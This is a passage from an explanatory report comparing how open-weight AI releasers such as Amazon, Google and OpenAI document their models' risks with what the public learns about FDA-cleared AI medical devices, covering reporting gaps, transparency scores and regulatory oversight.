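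Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on advanced AI, told customers to "post-train [Ergo] and judge it on your own work" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). This is sound advice, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also recommends that users of its closed model Nova 2 Lite assess it on their own content for each use. But it leaves customers to validate the model without knowing any of the releaser's assumptions.

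Gupta reports in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Ergo's licence allows commercial use and further training, and that the smallest official file is 626 gigabytes. Amazon's guides start with a server that sells for $400,000 to $500,000, so few hobbyists will run Ergo at home, though anyone can rent a suitable server. On the Hugging Face page, Amazon lists English as the model's language, so an integrator should be cautious about using it in any other language.

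### When the releaser's own documents have gaps

Information that a releaser leaves out tends to be missing from later documents too. NVIDIA publishes its own card for Kimi K3, in which it marks the collection and labelling of the training data "Undisclosed" and explains that Moonshot's original card doesn't disclose the datasets. A hospital supplier would learn no more about bias in the training data from NVIDIA than from Moonshot. K3.1 Pro has the same gap because Moonshot trained it from K3.

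A correction may not reach a model's users even when the releaser documents it well. In July 2025, Google added a bug fix to the release notes in MedGemma's model card. The original version lacked an end-of-image marker, which slightly worsened its answers to questions combining text and images. Google described the fault, the tasks it affected and the repair, much as a security advisory would.

Google described MedGemma's loss of quality only as subtle. A device maker would have had to estimate how many findings the fault could have hidden on X-rays, and record why it did or did not warn its customers. Anyone who downloaded MedGemma in May and never returned to the page would have kept using the faulty copy. After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a contest with $500,000 in prizes for people who found new safety problems. A contest is a good way to find faults, but it ends, whereas a device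 maker has to keep collecting reports.

### How typical these cards are

Large companies' model cards are much fuller than average. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found that only 14% of the Hugging Face cards they studied mentioned risks, and 96% of those copied the text from a small set of other cards. Fewer than 1% of the cards therefore had original descriptions of risks.

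Copying the parent model's card can be reasonable for a compressed version, which probably shares most of its parent's hazards and whose uploader may have nothing to add. Copying becomes a problem when the new model behaves differently. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example had copied the original card, its page would have contained a reassuring statement about overdoses that was no longer true. Many cards on the site also belong to experiments that hardly anyone uses, so the figures reflect uploaders' habits more than the models most people run.

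The researchers then built a tool that drafts a risk section automatically. It draws on 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents, finds risks reported for similar models, relates them to a particular use and suggests ways to reduce them. In a study with 50 developers, most preferred its reports to ordinary model cards. Like a device maker's search of accident reports on similar products, the tool can only find hazards that somebody has already written down.

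The best survey of the largest developers is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the fall probably comes from new indicators and newly included companies, so the same firms may not have disclosed less. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies were least open about their training data and computing, and about how people used their models and what effects this had. Use and effects are also the hardest things for a developer to know about once it has released a model's weights.

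A document can score highly without helping an integrator find hazards. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of the same index, gives Amazon's Nova models the point for explaining how the company acquired its training data. Amazon answered that it used licensing, web crawling, synthetic data and human-made data. That answers the question, but a hospital couldn't tell from it whether the training data included any Tigrinya.

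### What the public learns about a device

A device maker's risk management file usually stays private. FDA reviewers normally see it because the agency recommends that makers include it when they submit device software for review. In the EU, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices) examines the file for most devices above the lowest risk class. The FDA and notified bodies both have to protect trade secrets.

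For most AI-enabled devices in the United States, the public sees a summary of the company's 510(k) submission. It gives the intended use, compares the device with its predicate and describes the tests. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by the end of 2023, in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The summaries left out:

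- the design of the study in 46.7% of cases;
- the size of the training sample in 53.3%;
- the demographics of the patients in 95.5%.

Of the device summaries, 28.2% reported a safety assessment and 6.1% described risks to health. By that measure, they mention risk less often than Hugging Face cards do.

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers almost the same devices, so its results draw on largely the same evidence. Of the documents reviewed, 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity, 81.6% did not give patients' ages, and only 9% included a prospective study for monitoring the device after sale. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 items and found an average score of 3.3. Just over half had no reported performance figure.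 Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for machine learning in 2021.

Of the nine entries in the table, a typical device summary would cover intended use, partly cover estimates and omit most of the rest. It covers intended use better than any of the five open-weight releases, because the FDA clears a device only for a stated use. OpenAI's card covers hazards and test results more fully than most device summaries, but it is one of the best open-weight documents, so comparing it with an ordinary device summary favors open-weight developers.

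The maker may have given the FDA evidence, such as the patients' ages, that it left out of the public summary. But a hospital choosing between two devices can't use data that only the FDA has. Gaps in the summary may also matter for safety, since the recall study by Lee and colleagues found more recalls among devices with no reported clinical validation.

Some public documents about medical devices describe their risks. When the FDA creates a new type of device, as it did for interchangeable insulin controllers, it publishes a list of the risks to health and the measures that address each one. In the EU, makers of implants and the highest-risk devices must publish a summary that covers residual risks, after a notified body has checked it. This rule doesn't cover most AI software. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes a sample public summary containing a model card,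 an idea borrowed from AI developers.

### Who can find a mistake, and who can act on it

An FDA reviewer who notices a missing entry in a device file can ask for it and withhold clearance until the answer is good enough. Once a device is on sale, the agency can order studies, as it did for duodenoscopes. No reader of a model card can do either. METR came closest with gpt-oss, but OpenAI decided which of METR's recommendations to adopt.

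Review has also failed, as it did with the power morcellator. In the DePuy case, the public learned of the company's internal test results at a trial, after patients had received the implants. Surgeons or researchers might have objected if they had read those results earlier, but a private file depends on the judgment of the few people who see it.

Thousands of people can read a model card, and with open weights they can also run the model and test many of the developer's statements. If MedGemma does worse on a hospital's X-rays than Google reports, the hospital can find this out and publish the result without Google's permission. Outsiders can't test statements about what the developer did before release, such as which data it removed, which results it chose not to publish, or whether it set its criteria before it saw the scores.

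Before testing began, OpenAI could have published a checksum of the document containing its undisclosed thresholds for biology and chemistry. If it later showed the document to a reviewer, the reviewer could confirm that nobody had changed it since, and attackers would have learned nothing from the checksum.

Governments have so far mostly asked AI developers for transparency and seldom prescribed particular safeguards, according to Zhang. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share how they govern and reduce risks. Europe's Code of Practice comes closer to the device model. A provider that follows it sends the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each model covered by the safety chapter, and the report can contain details that would be unsafe to publish.

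For models outside that chapter, such as the drug-dose model, the public documents are all there is. A releaser can make them more useful by including a handover sheet, even when the results are unflattering. The releaser should withhold only what would help an attacker, such as the exact list of terms it used to filter dangerous data, and state which entries it has withheld. An integrator could then ask the releaser to show those entries to a regulator in confidence.
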